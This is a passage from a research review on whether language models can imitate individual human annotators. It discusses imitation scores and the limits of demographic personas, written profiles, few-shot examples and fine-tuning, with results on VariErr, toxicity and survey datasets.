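Here *p*(*b*) is the share of human explanations in category *b*, such as a range of lengths, and *q*(*b*) is the share of the model's explanations in that category. Identical distributions give 0. If 30% of the human explanations contain a negation and 10% of the model's do, the result with natural logarithms is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9), or about 0.15. The final figure is the average over all 20 features.

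A low figure means the model uses negations about as often as the human explanations do, though possibly on different items. The figure may also reflect the labels as much as the style. Explanations of neutral labels often point out that something is not mentioned, so a model that chooses neutral too rarely may also use too few negations. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing only explanations with the same label, which would separate the two effects.

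Measuring recognisability requires a classifier. Chen and colleagues reuse the method they had tried on the human annotations, averaging the embeddings of 20 outputs at a time. The classifier gives each of the four annotators a probability. Its "confidence" is the average probability it gives to the intended annotator, and guessing would produce 0.25. Researchers who study writing style use a similar method, authorship attribution, to test whether a model can pass for a particular writer, as in *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025). One weakness is that a text unlike any of the four annotators can still receive high confidence for the one it resembles most, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

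The last measure uses a separate language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge imitations one item at a time. The judge receives the item, the imitating model's label and explanation, and the four annotators' own annotations of that item, shuffled and unnamed. It then picks the annotation that the output most resembles, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Because all four annotations concern the same text, the judge can't succeed by recognising the topic. But annotators often give the same label for nearly the same reason, which makes even a perfect imitation hard to match to the right person. The judge is also instructed to weigh label, meaning, reasoning and wording together, so a correct choice doesn't show which of them mattered. Changing the order of the candidates typically moved the judge's accuracy by two to six percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak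 evidence that one is better.

### The imitation score

High classifier confidence doesn't show that a model responded to its target. If everything it wrote sounded like Annotator 2, it would get high confidence for Annotator 2 without any information about that person. Chen and colleagues correct for this with an imitation score:

(*C*(target outputs) − *C*(outputs for others)) / (*C*(human target) − *C*(outputs for others))

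Each *C* is the classifier's confidence that a set of texts comes from the target annotator. "Outputs for others" are what the same method produces when the model is supposed to imitate the other annotators, and "human target" means the target's own annotations. If the three confidences are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.95, the score is

(0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

The model has moved 40% of the way from its outputs for other people to the real annotator. A score of 0 means that choosing this annotator as the target did not change how closely the output resembled the annotator. A negative score means that it made the resemblance worse. For example, if the confidence were 0.15 instead of 0.50, the score would be about −0.07.

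A confidence of 0.98 would give a score of 1.04, meaning the classifier recognises the model's outputs more easily than the annotator's own. This is exaggeration, not better imitation. Annotator 1 often writes "It is not clear whether", but not in every explanation, so a model that always used the phrase would be easier to recognise and less like the person. Chen and colleagues also interpret scores above 1 as amplified recognisability rather than more authentic behaviour. A model could also exaggerate and still score just below 1 if it overdid one habit and missed another.

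Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, had already described this kind of failure as caricature. They define a caricature as output that differs recognisably from the model's default and exaggerates the traits that set the persona apart. For example, GPT-4 kept to the topic when it wrote about computers and electronics as "a person", but concentrated on identity when it wrote as a nonbinary person. Their exaggeration score has the same form as the imitation score but different end points: 0 is output with no persona, and 1 is output about the persona with no topic. A high value is therefore a warning sign even when it is well below 1.

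The imitation score can also make small differences look large. If the outputs for other annotators receive a confidence of 0.80 and those for the target receive 0.85, the score is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. That is not much below the 0.40 in the first example, where the confidences differed by 0.30. The separate confidences are therefore worth checking, and Chen and colleagues also report them for their fine-tuned models.

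The choice of classifier also changes how recognisable a model has to be to score 1, the human end of the scale. Chen and colleagues trained the classifier for the final scores on all the human annotations, including those for the test items, and its average confidence on the human test annotations was 0.951. A version trained without the test annotations averaged 0.889.

### Recognisable wording with the wrong labels

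A model's output can be highly recognisable as a particular annotator's even when its labels are wrong. Suppose Annotator 1 labels an item as a contradiction, but the model labels it neutral and begins its explanation with "It is not clear whether". The explanation still sounds like Annotator 1, and the label is only one word of the text that is embedded for the classifier.

Averaging across items hides whether each label is right for its item. If a model gave 20 plausible answers in Annotator 1's style and someone then moved them all to different items, many labels would be wrong, but the average would hardly change.

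In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama model had an imitation score of 0.946 on VariErr but matched only 51% of the target annotators' labels. If the test items resemble the rest of the dataset, always answering neutral would match about as many. Their human evaluation doesn't settle whether the imitation was faithful, because raters were told not to judge only by whether the label matched and could count an explanation as plausible for an annotator even with an imperfect label.

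### Conditions for a claim of faithful imitation

A convincing claim needs evidence from items that the model has not seen in its prompt or training. The results should meet these conditions:

1. The labels change with the target annotator by more than they change between repeated runs or after irrelevant changes to the prompt.
2. The label shares match those of the individual annotator as well as those of the group.
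3. The model matches more of the annotator's labels than it would by always giving that person's most common label, and it matches some of the labels on which the annotator departs from the consensus. The person's own consistency limits how high the agreement can go.
4. Labels produced for the annotator match that person better than labels produced for other people do. This has to hold for each annotator separately, including those with similar habits, and for the labels without the explanations. No other condition is as important, because a model that gives everyone the same labels cannot meet it.
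5. If the claim extends to explanations, they should be about as recognisable as the annotator's own, and they should accompany the right labels.

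## What demographic personas do to a model's labels

A demographic persona is the cheapest way to tell a model whom to imitate, because the researcher needs none of the person's labels. The argument for using one has three premises:

1. Traits such as age, gender, race and education shape how people label texts.
2. Language models have learned from their training data how these traits do so.
3. When a prompt names someone's traits, the model applies what it has learned, and its labels then match that person's.

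Any of these could be false even if the others are true. Older and younger annotators might label alike, or differ in ways that the training data doesn't reveal. A model could also be right about a group but wrong about most of its members. Researchers have tested the argument mainly on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, where a person's background seems more likely to matter than in NLI.

### How much of a label an annotator's traits explain

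Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much traits matter in ten datasets that record both individual labels and facts about the annotators. For each dataset they fitted a regression of this form:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *βp*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the rating that annotator *j* gave text *i*, and *p*ⱼ stands for the annotator's traits. *u*ᵢ is the effect of the text, since some comments strike nearly everyone as toxic, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remainder. The table shows how the variance in ratings divides among these three terms for four of the datasets.

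| Task | Traits | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Irony in social media posts | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of online comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

Across ten datasets, traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The highest figure comes from a toxicity dataset that also recorded annotators' attitudes and habits, so demographics alone would probably explain less. Even explaining 10% of the variance helps little in predicting one person's ratings. It reduces the typical error by only about 5%, because the error is proportional to the square root of the remaining variance, and √0.9 is about 0.95.

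The regression may underestimate the effect of traits because it adds up their separate effects and misses combinations, such as education mattering more for younger people. Hu and Collier call it a weak baseline for that reason. Some of the unexplained variance must come from annotators' inconsistency, which no description of them could predict, but much of it probably reflects lasting differences between people with the same demographic traits.

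Traits explain a lot in some settings. Hu and Collier ran the same kind of regression on votes in the 2012 US presidential election and explained 72% of the variance, using a survey that covered attitudes and habits as well as demographics. American voters often follow their social and political groups, while a tweet is more open to individual interpretation.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give an example from toxicity labelling in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every White annotator is.

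They tested whether knowing an annotator's demographic group helps predict that person's labels, using about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. Their basic model had a shared language component and a separate output layer for each annotator. They then inserted a layer shared by all annotators of the same gender, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups, which kept the extra layers but made the groups meaningless.

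The real groups did no better than the shuffled ones. On a score from 0 to 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight, predictions for women scored 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. No difference was statistically significant for any trait.

This is strong evidence that a person's traits add little once a model has some of that person's labels, as this model did. Researchers usually turn to a persona when they have no labels, and a group average could still be a useful first guess in that case. Orlikowski and colleagues accept this and don't claim that demographics are useless. They also looked at one trait at a time and at toxicity in general. Traits might matter more for comments that attack the annotator's own group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) later examined a similar question using fine-tuned language models.

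There is even less reason to expect a link between demographics and labels in NLI. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues that found no significant differences between men's and women's labels on four tasks, including NLI.

### Gains that do not depend on the annotator

The first large test of demographic prompts, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, covered 17 models and seven datasets on toxicity, hate speech, stance and sentiment. The models, such as InstructGPT and Flan-T5, are long out of date, but the results show why gains from a persona are hard to interpret. In extreme cases, adding personas changed up to 80% of a model's labels. The changes depended heavily on the model, and no text's label changed in all of them. Models whose labels changed more did not improve more.

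Accuracy rose by up to eight percentage points, but the gains were smaller for individual annotators. The researchers could test individual annotators on only two datasets, because the other five didn't include the annotators' real traits. InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment when the prompt described the annotator correctly. Another model, OPT-IML, gained three and four points, but both models still got more than half of the labels wrong.

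For the other five datasets, the researchers borrowed profiles from the annotators of a toxicity dataset. OPT-IML's accuracy on one set of news comments still rose from 58% to 64%, which should not happen if personas work by describing the annotator. The gain may have come from taking a majority vote over the labels produced with different profiles, since the prompt without a profile produced only one label per comment.

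Hu and Collier prompted models with annotators' traits and had them predict people's ratings of possibly toxic tweets. Llama-2-70b's predictions explained 17% of the variance in those ratings without a persona and 40% with one. The traits themselves explained only about 3% of the variance, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The persona may have led a weak model to use the rating scale more sensibly. GPT-4, which was much better at the task without a persona, got slightly worse with one, falling from 56% to 53%.

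A persona can make labels more accurate without making them more like the annotator's. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the model someone else's traits, or a placebo prompt with irrelevant details such as a house number, and checking whether accuracy still improves.

### Survey questions, where traits matter more

Models seem to have learned some real connections between traits and answers. Hu and Collier had models take on the personas of 600 respondents to the election survey and answer 21 of its questions, then compared the results with a regression trained on the real answers. The models did better on questions where respondents' traits explained more of the variance in answers. The best open model captured about 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. But when traits explained less than a tenth of the variance, as in most of the labelling datasets,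 even the best models made little use of them.

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a related pattern with newer models. They tested six models on four surveys from Germany and the United States, with personas built from five of each respondent's other answers. Personas brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one, and worked best on questions that divided people. Without personas, the models did better on questions that most people answered the same way. When nearly everyone agrees, the model's default answer is already close to the common one, so personal details can improve it only a little.

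The same experiment also tested whether models can identify which facts about a person matter. In one condition, the model selected five survey questions as the most useful for predicting the answer to another. In a second, the researchers chose the five whose answers correlated most strongly with that answer. Personas built from the correlated questions gave better predictions. When models scored the importance of each question repeatedly, their rankings agreed only weakly to moderately between runs. A model may be able to use a relevant fact in the prompt even if it cannot pick that fact out beforehand. However, calculating the correlations requires real answers to the question the model is supposed to predict.

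Neither study establishes what would happen with an annotator's labels. The personas included political attitudes and other opinions, which are more informative about a person than age or gender. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues also compared only population totals, not individual respondents' answers.

### Whom personas help and whom they hurt

To find out whether a persona brings a model closer to the group it names, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 models with downloadable weights. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails, each on a five-point scale. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave each rating, and compared these probabilities with how a group's annotators had spread their ratings:

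*s* = 1 − EMD / 4

The earth mover's distance (EMD) between two distributions is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it must travel. The score *s* is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when one puts all its probability on the lowest rating and the other puts all of it on the highest.

In one example, a Reddit comment attacks religious men for telling women what to do with their bodies. Two of the four male annotators gave it the second-lowest rating for offensiveness, and the other two gave it the middle rating. Two of the four women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle rating and one chose "very offensive". Without a persona, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put most of its probability on the middle rating and the one above it. With a male persona, the model shifted towards lower ratings, and its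 score against the men's ratings rose from 0.76 to 0.91.

With a female persona, the same model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Its score against the women was 0.67, hardly better than the 0.64 it had without a persona. The model went from overestimating how offensive the comment was to underestimating it, and it gave almost no probability to the higher ratings that two of the women chose.

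Across the three tasks, models without a persona matched White and college-educated annotators best. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) had reported difficulty identifying such a default, because demographic categories explained little of the difference between human and model labels. In the newer study, the gap between White and Black annotators is also small, averaging 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions.

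Adding a persona improved 10 of the 11 base models, which have learned only to continue text, and on average helped every group. Instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests, as chatbots do. Personas helped five of these 12 models, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect on these models was close to zero, but it was positive for White annotators and men and negative for Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where a Black persona lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.074.

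For some groups, the table compares the gap between their average rating and the overall average with how far the persona moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point scale is 0.25.

| Task | Group | Real difference | Effect of persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
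| Offensiveness | Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black annotators found the comments about a fifth of a step more offensive than average, but the Black persona exaggerated the difference by half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the female persona raised the models' ratings. On politeness, the Asian persona moved ratings in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that personas bring out stereotyped expectations of a group.

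Whether a shift improved the match also depended on where the model's ratings started. On offensiveness, ratings that rose tended to move away from people's, so even a shift in the right direction could worsen the match. On politeness, models without a persona averaged 0.38, against 0.58 for people. Personas usually raised the ratings and so improved the match, although only 5 of the 11 tested moved them in the direction in which the named group really differed. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting a general error, much as with the borrowed profiles.

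Adding more traits did not solve the problem. A persona that was both Black and female lowered the match on offensiveness by 0.087, the largest loss in the study. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) likewise reports that extra attributes can reduce agreement with people. Researchers phrase personas in different ways, and *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) classifies these phrasings by how the prompt assigns the role and signals the traits.

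The comparison with real groups is also limited because each text had only about six ratings on average, so a group's score could come from just one or two people. In checks that allowed for this, Occhipinti and colleagues found the same order of groups for instruction-tuned models, but smaller gaps between them. They advise against using personas instead of recruiting annotators from those groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives similar advice and uses labels from people to correct the models' estimates.

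### Hate-speech labels and the reasons for them

A persona could also change how a model justifies a label. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* tested this by having three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful and pick out the words that led to the label. Each of the 21 personas named one characteristic, such as a religion, a political view or being lonely.

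Mistral-Medium's labels improved with 11 of the 21 personas. For Qwen3-32B, 16 of the personas made the labels significantly worse. The choice of words did not improve significantly in the other two models either, and several personas made it worse.

The personas that helped Mistral most were "atheist", "not lonely" and "white". All three models tended to label posts as more hateful than the annotators had, and the more successful personas reduced this tendency. As in the politeness ratings, the improvement seems to come from correcting a general bias. Not being lonely has no obvious connection to judging hate speech well. If each persona contributed its own group's perspective, the best ones would probably vary with whether a post concerned gender, race or religion, but they were much the same.

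Personas affected the models' wording much more clearly than their labels, and could make a model sound like a different person or a caricature of one. Asked to label a post as someone with no formal education, GPT-OSS-120B wrote "I ain't never been to school much" before calling the post offensive. As someone with higher education, it discussed "power dynamics" and called the same post hate speech. Mistral's reasoning was far easier to read with the less educated persona, but its labels and the words that justified them were mostly the same across education personas.

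The same study used two datasets with labels from real demographic groups, one on film reviews and one on commonsense questions. Giving the model a persona that matched the group did not significantly improve its agreement with the group's labels. A different persona sometimes produced labels closer to the group's.

### Variety among personas

Personas may disagree with one another much less than real annotators do. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, found this when they had Llama2-13B relabel two datasets. HS-Brexit contains 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, labelled by three Muslim or immigrant annotators and three researchers with a Western background. ConvAbuse contains about 4,000 conversations in which people may be abusing a chatbot, labelled by eight experts in gender studies.

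The six human annotators of HS-Brexit agreed at only 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha. Llama's six personas agreed at 0.81 at the least random setting and still at 0.58 at the most random one. On ConvAbuse, the figures were 0.65 for people and between 0.60 and 0.91 for the personas. Some of the personas' disagreement at the most random setting would be due to chance.

The researchers then looked for the persona whose labels came closest to each human annotator's. In ConvAbuse, seven of the eight annotators matched "Olivia", a white British woman, and the other matched "Sophia", a white woman from the United Kingdom. The persona "Emma" had the same description as Olivia except for the name, but was nobody's closest match. The method records only the best match, so Emma may have been a close second, but their shared traits can't explain why Olivia came first. In HS-Brexit, the "male Muslim migrant"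 persona was the closest match for two annotators from the Western group.

This is weak evidence about current models. Llama2-13B is old, and the HS-Brexit prompt asked whether a tweet expressed hate towards Brexit, although the dataset is about hate speech in tweets on Brexit and immigration. But it shows that a model given one persona per annotator can still produce fewer points of view than there were annotators.

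More detailed personas can produce more varied labels. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) took 1,000 short descriptions of invented people from a large collection, including a retiree in Auckland who often has barbecues with her neighbours and a project manager sceptical of a particular technology. Two small models labelled 571 posts as toxic or not, once with each persona and 1,000 times without one. The quality of the labels varied much more with personas than without them.

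Some of the variation was systematic. When the researchers ran 90 of the personas 30 more times each, the personas kept almost the same order in how well their labels matched the human majority. Personas with similar descriptions also tended to label alike. These results are better evidence of control than a count of changed labels, because they show that a given description has a repeatable effect.

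Some of the effects also resembled differences between real groups. Earlier research had found that conservative annotators were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher added the word "black" or "conservative" to otherwise neutral personas and tested them with two models, Qwen and Mistral. Qwen rated the toxicity of anti-Black posts at an average of 4.69 out of 5 with Black personas and 4.61 with conservative ones. Mistral's ratings differed slightly in the opposite direction. Only Qwen's effect on anti-Black posts was statistically significant.

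The difference was sometimes much larger on individual posts. Qwen's Black personas rated a friendly greeting containing a reclaimed racial slur 2.31 points lower than its conservative personas did. Real annotators had shown a similar split over such posts. This is the best evidence here that a persona can draw on something true about how groups read a text. However, the personas were invented, so they had no real annotator's labels to match.

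### From a group to one of its members

Personas can reproduce some differences between groups, though not reliably, and a group is easier to estimate than a person. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses this difference in difficulty to explain why earlier results were mixed. A model can estimate a group's average without accounting for how its members differ, because their differences cancel out, but it has to get those differences right to imitate one member. Hu and Collier add that models tend to treat a group as more uniform than it is.

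Even a perfect imitation of a group would often be wrong about its members. Suppose a model reproduced the four women's ratings of the Reddit comment exactly, giving probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% to the three ratings they chose. Its score *s* would be 1. But if it drew a rating at random from those probabilities, it would match a given woman's rating only

0.50² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375

or 37.5% of the time on average. If it always chose the most common rating, it would match two of the four women, and would be wrong about the other two every time.

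Few studies have checked personas against the people they describe. Ashcraft (2025) gave GPT-4o the demographics of each participant in a study of emotional reactions to images, had it rate the same images, and compared its ratings with the participant's own. Ashcraft concluded that demographic prompting failed to account for differences between individuals. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* found small gains for individual annotators, but didn't test whether a model given one annotator's traits matched that person better than it matched someone with different traits.

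Models may do better with a richer description of a person than with demographics alone. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2026) in which models predicted people's survey answers best from long interviews. Structured survey data worked about as well, but performance dropped considerably when the prompt gave only age, gender, race and political ideology. An interview contains a person's own statements, so it gives the model much more information than a demographic persona does.

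None of these experiments tested whether a persona reproduces an annotator's habits in NLI, such as a preference for the neutral label. VariErr would be a poor dataset for testing this, since classmates can share most of the traits a persona would name. A model needs information about how each one labels to tell them apart.

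## Imitation from an annotator's own past labels

An annotator's past labels are direct evidence of how that person decides, which a demographic persona lacks. A model can receive them as examples, as a written profile or as training data. Profiles are the hardest of these to judge because two detailed studies found very different results on how well they work.

### How much a written profile keeps

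Sorensen and colleagues treat a profile as a form of compression. An encoder model writes the profile, and a decoder model uses it to assign a probability to each possible rating of a new item. If the profile keeps the relevant information, the decoder should predict almost as well as one that sees the annotator's past ratings.

They prompted the encoder without training it, partly so that its profiles would stay readable. The best encoder was Gemini 1.5 Pro. They trained the decoder, Gemma 2 9B, on profiles and ratings from half of the raters, then tested it on the other half. For each rater, the ratings used to write the profile were separate from the ratings to be predicted.

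To compare profiles with other descriptions of a rater, they measured "usable information". Let *g*(*r*) be any description of rater *r*, such as a profile, a list of traits or a set of examples. After training a decoder with that kind of description, they calculated its average loss on *N* held-out ratings:

*L*(*g*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *g*(*r*))

They also trained a decoder that received no information about the rater. The usable information in a description is the amount by which it lowers the loss:

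*I*(*g*) = *L*(no information) − *L*(*g*)

Suppose someone rated a comment toxic. A decoder with no information gives "toxic" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. With the person's profile, it gives 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. The profile's value on this item is the reduction in loss, 0.47. If the person had rated the comment harmless, the same prediction would have raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.61, so a description that leads to confident mistakes can have negative value.

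This measure avoids a problem with many of the persona experiments, in which a prompt improved the labels for reasons unrelated to the person. Both decoders have the same training, so both can learn how people in general use the rating scale, and any remaining difference should come from the description. However, the information is "usable" only relative to a particular decoder, and a weaker decoder might extract no information from the same profile.

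On the four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings, the person's own examples carried the most information. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of it, so if the examples lowered the loss by 0.10, the profile lowered it by more than 0.07. Profiles written by two smaller Gemma models helped on three of the datasets but not on the one about toxic conversations with chatbots. Demographic traits added little, except on a survey of political opinions, where they included political affiliation.

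Only three of the four datasets, those on political opinions, hate speech and toxicity, provide evidence about individual people. The fourth contains moral judgments, and Sorensen and colleagues counted each value, right or duty in it as a separate "rater".

A profile can also predict well without capturing anything unique to a person. To find out how many kinds of rater there were, the researchers sorted people into a few groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. With two groups, the shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information on toxicity and 51% on political opinions. With eight, they did about as well as individual profiles. The two toxicity profiles differed mainly in how much offensive language raters tolerated. Much of the success on these two datasets may therefore come from recognising a type of rater. Grouping kept less of the information on hate speech, which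 could mean that people differ in more individual ways on that subject or that the method missed the right groups.

The profiles did influence predictions in ways that make sense to a reader. Given two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities, Gemini correctly matched them 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. But the researchers had picked the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, so the result is weak evidence about subtle differences between people.

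### Profiles and examples on VariErr

Chen and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to produce an annotator's NLI label and explain it as that person would. They used 300 VariErr items for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing. All four annotators had labelled every test item, so each accuracy figure is based on 400 labels. The main experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

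To create a profile, they gave the model 50 of the annotator's past answers and this instruction:

> Write a compact profile that can guide another LLM to imitate this annotator.

The prompt also told the model not to predict labels for the samples. The same small model then used its own profile to label new items. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with two kinds of fine-tuning for comparison. An imitation score of 0 means the choice of target made no difference, and 1 means the output was as recognisable as the annotator's own labels.

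| Information about the annotator | VariErr: same label | VariErr: imitation score | R2: same score | R2: imitation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 47.2% | −0.03 | 29.2% | 0.00 |
| Profile | 49.2% | −0.35 | 27.8% | 0.65 |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 0.18 | 40.7% | 0.81 |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 0.53 | 41.5% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, one model for all four | 63.2% | 0.31 | 44.3% | 0.81 |
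| Fine-tuning, one adapter each | 63.8% | 0.86 | 45.0% | 0.94 |

On VariErr, the profile matched two percentage points more of the labels than a bare name did, a difference that could easily be chance with 400 labels. None of the prompts clearly beat always answering "neutral", which would match about 53% of the labels if the test items resemble the rest of the dataset.

The negative imitation score is more surprising. It means that the model's explanations for a given annotator resembled that person's writing less than its explanations for the other three did. The profile also made the style of the explanations less human. Average divergence from the human explanations across the 20 style features rose from 2.39 with a bare name to 4.39 with a profile, but fell to 0.69 with examples.

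Some of the profiles are poor descriptions. Llama's profile of Annotator 2 associates contradiction with statements that exclude each other and neutral with unclear ones, which is close to a definition of the labels. It omits that this person chose neutral more often than anyone else. It also lists "usually" and "typically" as characteristic words, while Chen and colleagues, who read the explanations, picked out "could", "maybe" and "we do not know".

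Qwen's profiles have a different weakness. The profiles of Annotators 0 and 1 both describe someone who is reluctant to choose entailment and treats neutral as the default. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they give a model little basis for answering differently for each annotator.

Examples helped more, but adding more of them did not steadily improve the labels. This table shows the percentage of VariErr labels that Qwen3-4B matched when given different numbers of past answers.

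| Past answers used | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 46 | 53 | 46 | 53 | 55 | 53 | 57 | 54 |
| Profile | 55 | 54 | 54 | 52 | 53 | 51 | 56 | 49 |
| Both | 56 | 54 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 56 | 58 | 55 |

A profile based on three answers did better than one based on 50. The main comparison used 50 answers throughout, the number at which profiles did worst, so it slightly understates their performance. Even the best profile matched only 56% of the labels.

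Recognisability varied much more. When Llama had both a profile and past answers, the classifier's average confidence in the intended annotator was 0.61 with three answers, 0.07 with five and 0.50 with ten. Guessing would give 0.25. A researcher who tested only one of these amounts could have concluded that the method worked well or that it failed completely.

### Larger models and an easier task

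The results might be weak because the models are small, so Chen and colleagues repeated some of the prompts with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. They did not fine-tune either of these larger models or test a profile without examples.

| Model, with a profile and 50 examples | VariErr: same label | VariErr: imitation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 0.43 |
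| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.0% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.5% | 0.57 |

Qwen3-235B matched more labels than any of the fine-tuned small models, but its imitation score was well below the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's 0.86. It also matched more labels than Llama-3.1-70B while being less recognisable. A model can evidently get better at NLI, and so agree more with sensible annotators in general, without becoming much more like a particular annotator.

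These models are much weaker than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so their results do not show the limit of what prompting can do. Label accuracy rose with size in both model families, and a stronger model might also write better profiles. The gain in imitation is harder to extrapolate because it was large for Llama and very small for Qwen.

The paraphrase dataset R2 was much easier to imitate. Its annotators differ sharply in how generously they score, and some use stock phrases. One often wrote "same topic" or "different topics", while another compared what "Q1 asks" with what "Q2 asks". A few examples are enough to show these habits. With a profile and five past answers, the classifier's confidence in Qwen3-4B's output was already 0.96. With 50 answers, the imitation score was slightly higher than after fine-tuning.

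The annotators' scores were harder to reproduce. A profile alone raised Qwen3-4B's imitation score on R2 from 0 to 0.65, but the model matched slightly fewer of the annotators' scores than with only a name. The average distance between its score and the annotator's stayed at about 2.5 points on the 11-point scale. The profile apparently helped the model imitate how each annotator writes, but not how high or low that person scores. Examples reduced the distance to 1.7 points.

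### Why the two studies disagree about profiles

The most important difference between the studies is probably the decoder. Sorensen and colleagues trained theirs on many raters' profiles and ratings, so it could learn how a phrase such as "high tolerance for offensive language" relates to the answers in a particular dataset. Chen and colleagues gave the profile to a model without this training. "Very strict on semantic precision" may describe the annotator accurately, but without the training, how many entailments to change to neutrals is a guess.

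The models that wrote the profiles also differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro was much more capable than Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B. In the study by Sorensen and colleagues, weaker encoders wrote less useful profiles.

The tasks may matter just as much. When the task is to rate comments, a sentence about someone's tolerance for swearing applies to hundreds of them, and the model has only a rating to predict. VariErr annotators differ little from one another, and their labels depend mostly on the item. A model imitating them must also reproduce their explanations, and a summary discards most of the wording that makes those explanations recognisable. R2 only partly supports this reading. Qwen3-4B became recognisable there from a profile alone, but Llama-3.2-3B had an imitation score of just 0.18. The profile did not help either model match the annotators' scores, so an easier task was not enough by itself.

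The measures are not comparable either. A profile that keeps 70% of the usable information in the examples may still leave many individual ratings wrong, because the examples themselves may reduce the loss only modestly. Researchers could test which difference matters most by giving VariErr profiles written by a strong encoder to a decoder trained on other annotators' profiles, but neither study did this. The results so far suggest that a profile is useful when a model has learned how to apply it, and unreliable when a small model must both write and interpret it. The content of a profile also depends on which model writes it, and two models can contradict each other about the same annotator.

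### Whose examples they are

Examples from another annotator can also improve a model's labels, since any set of answers shows how people use the scale. A researcher can isolate the effect of the annotator's own past labels by replacing them with someone else's and keeping everything else the same. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with experts who scored product ideas that language models had generated from patents.

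The dataset contains 3,109 scores for 307 ideas. The experts used the same written criteria but often disagreed. On technical validity, for example, Hirota and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha between −0.40 and −0.03 in the three fields they covered, which is less agreement than chance would produce. The experts agreed more on which ideas belonged in the top half of their own lists.

The researchers then had language models predict each expert's scores after seeing up to nine scored examples. The examples were scored either by that expert (the "personalized" judge) or by other experts (the "aggregate" judge), and always came from different patents than the idea being judged. Four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, usually agreed better with the expert when they saw examples that expert had scored, and the advantage was larger for the larger models.

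The table gives two of the comparisons. "Overlap" is the number of ideas that both the judge and the expert scored above their own median, divided by the number that at least one of them scored above their own median. The alpha values are from a separate test with GPT-5 mini.

| Criterion | Overlap, others' examples | Overlap, expert's own | GPT-5 mini alpha, others' examples | GPT-5 mini alpha, expert's own |
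|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.747 | 0.780 | −0.083 | 0.084 |
| Technical validity | 0.594 | 0.714 | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Innovativeness | 0.759 | 0.715 | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.718 | 0.725 | −0.028 | −0.119 |
| Need for the product | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Market size | 0.567 | 0.648 | 0.048 | 0.257 |

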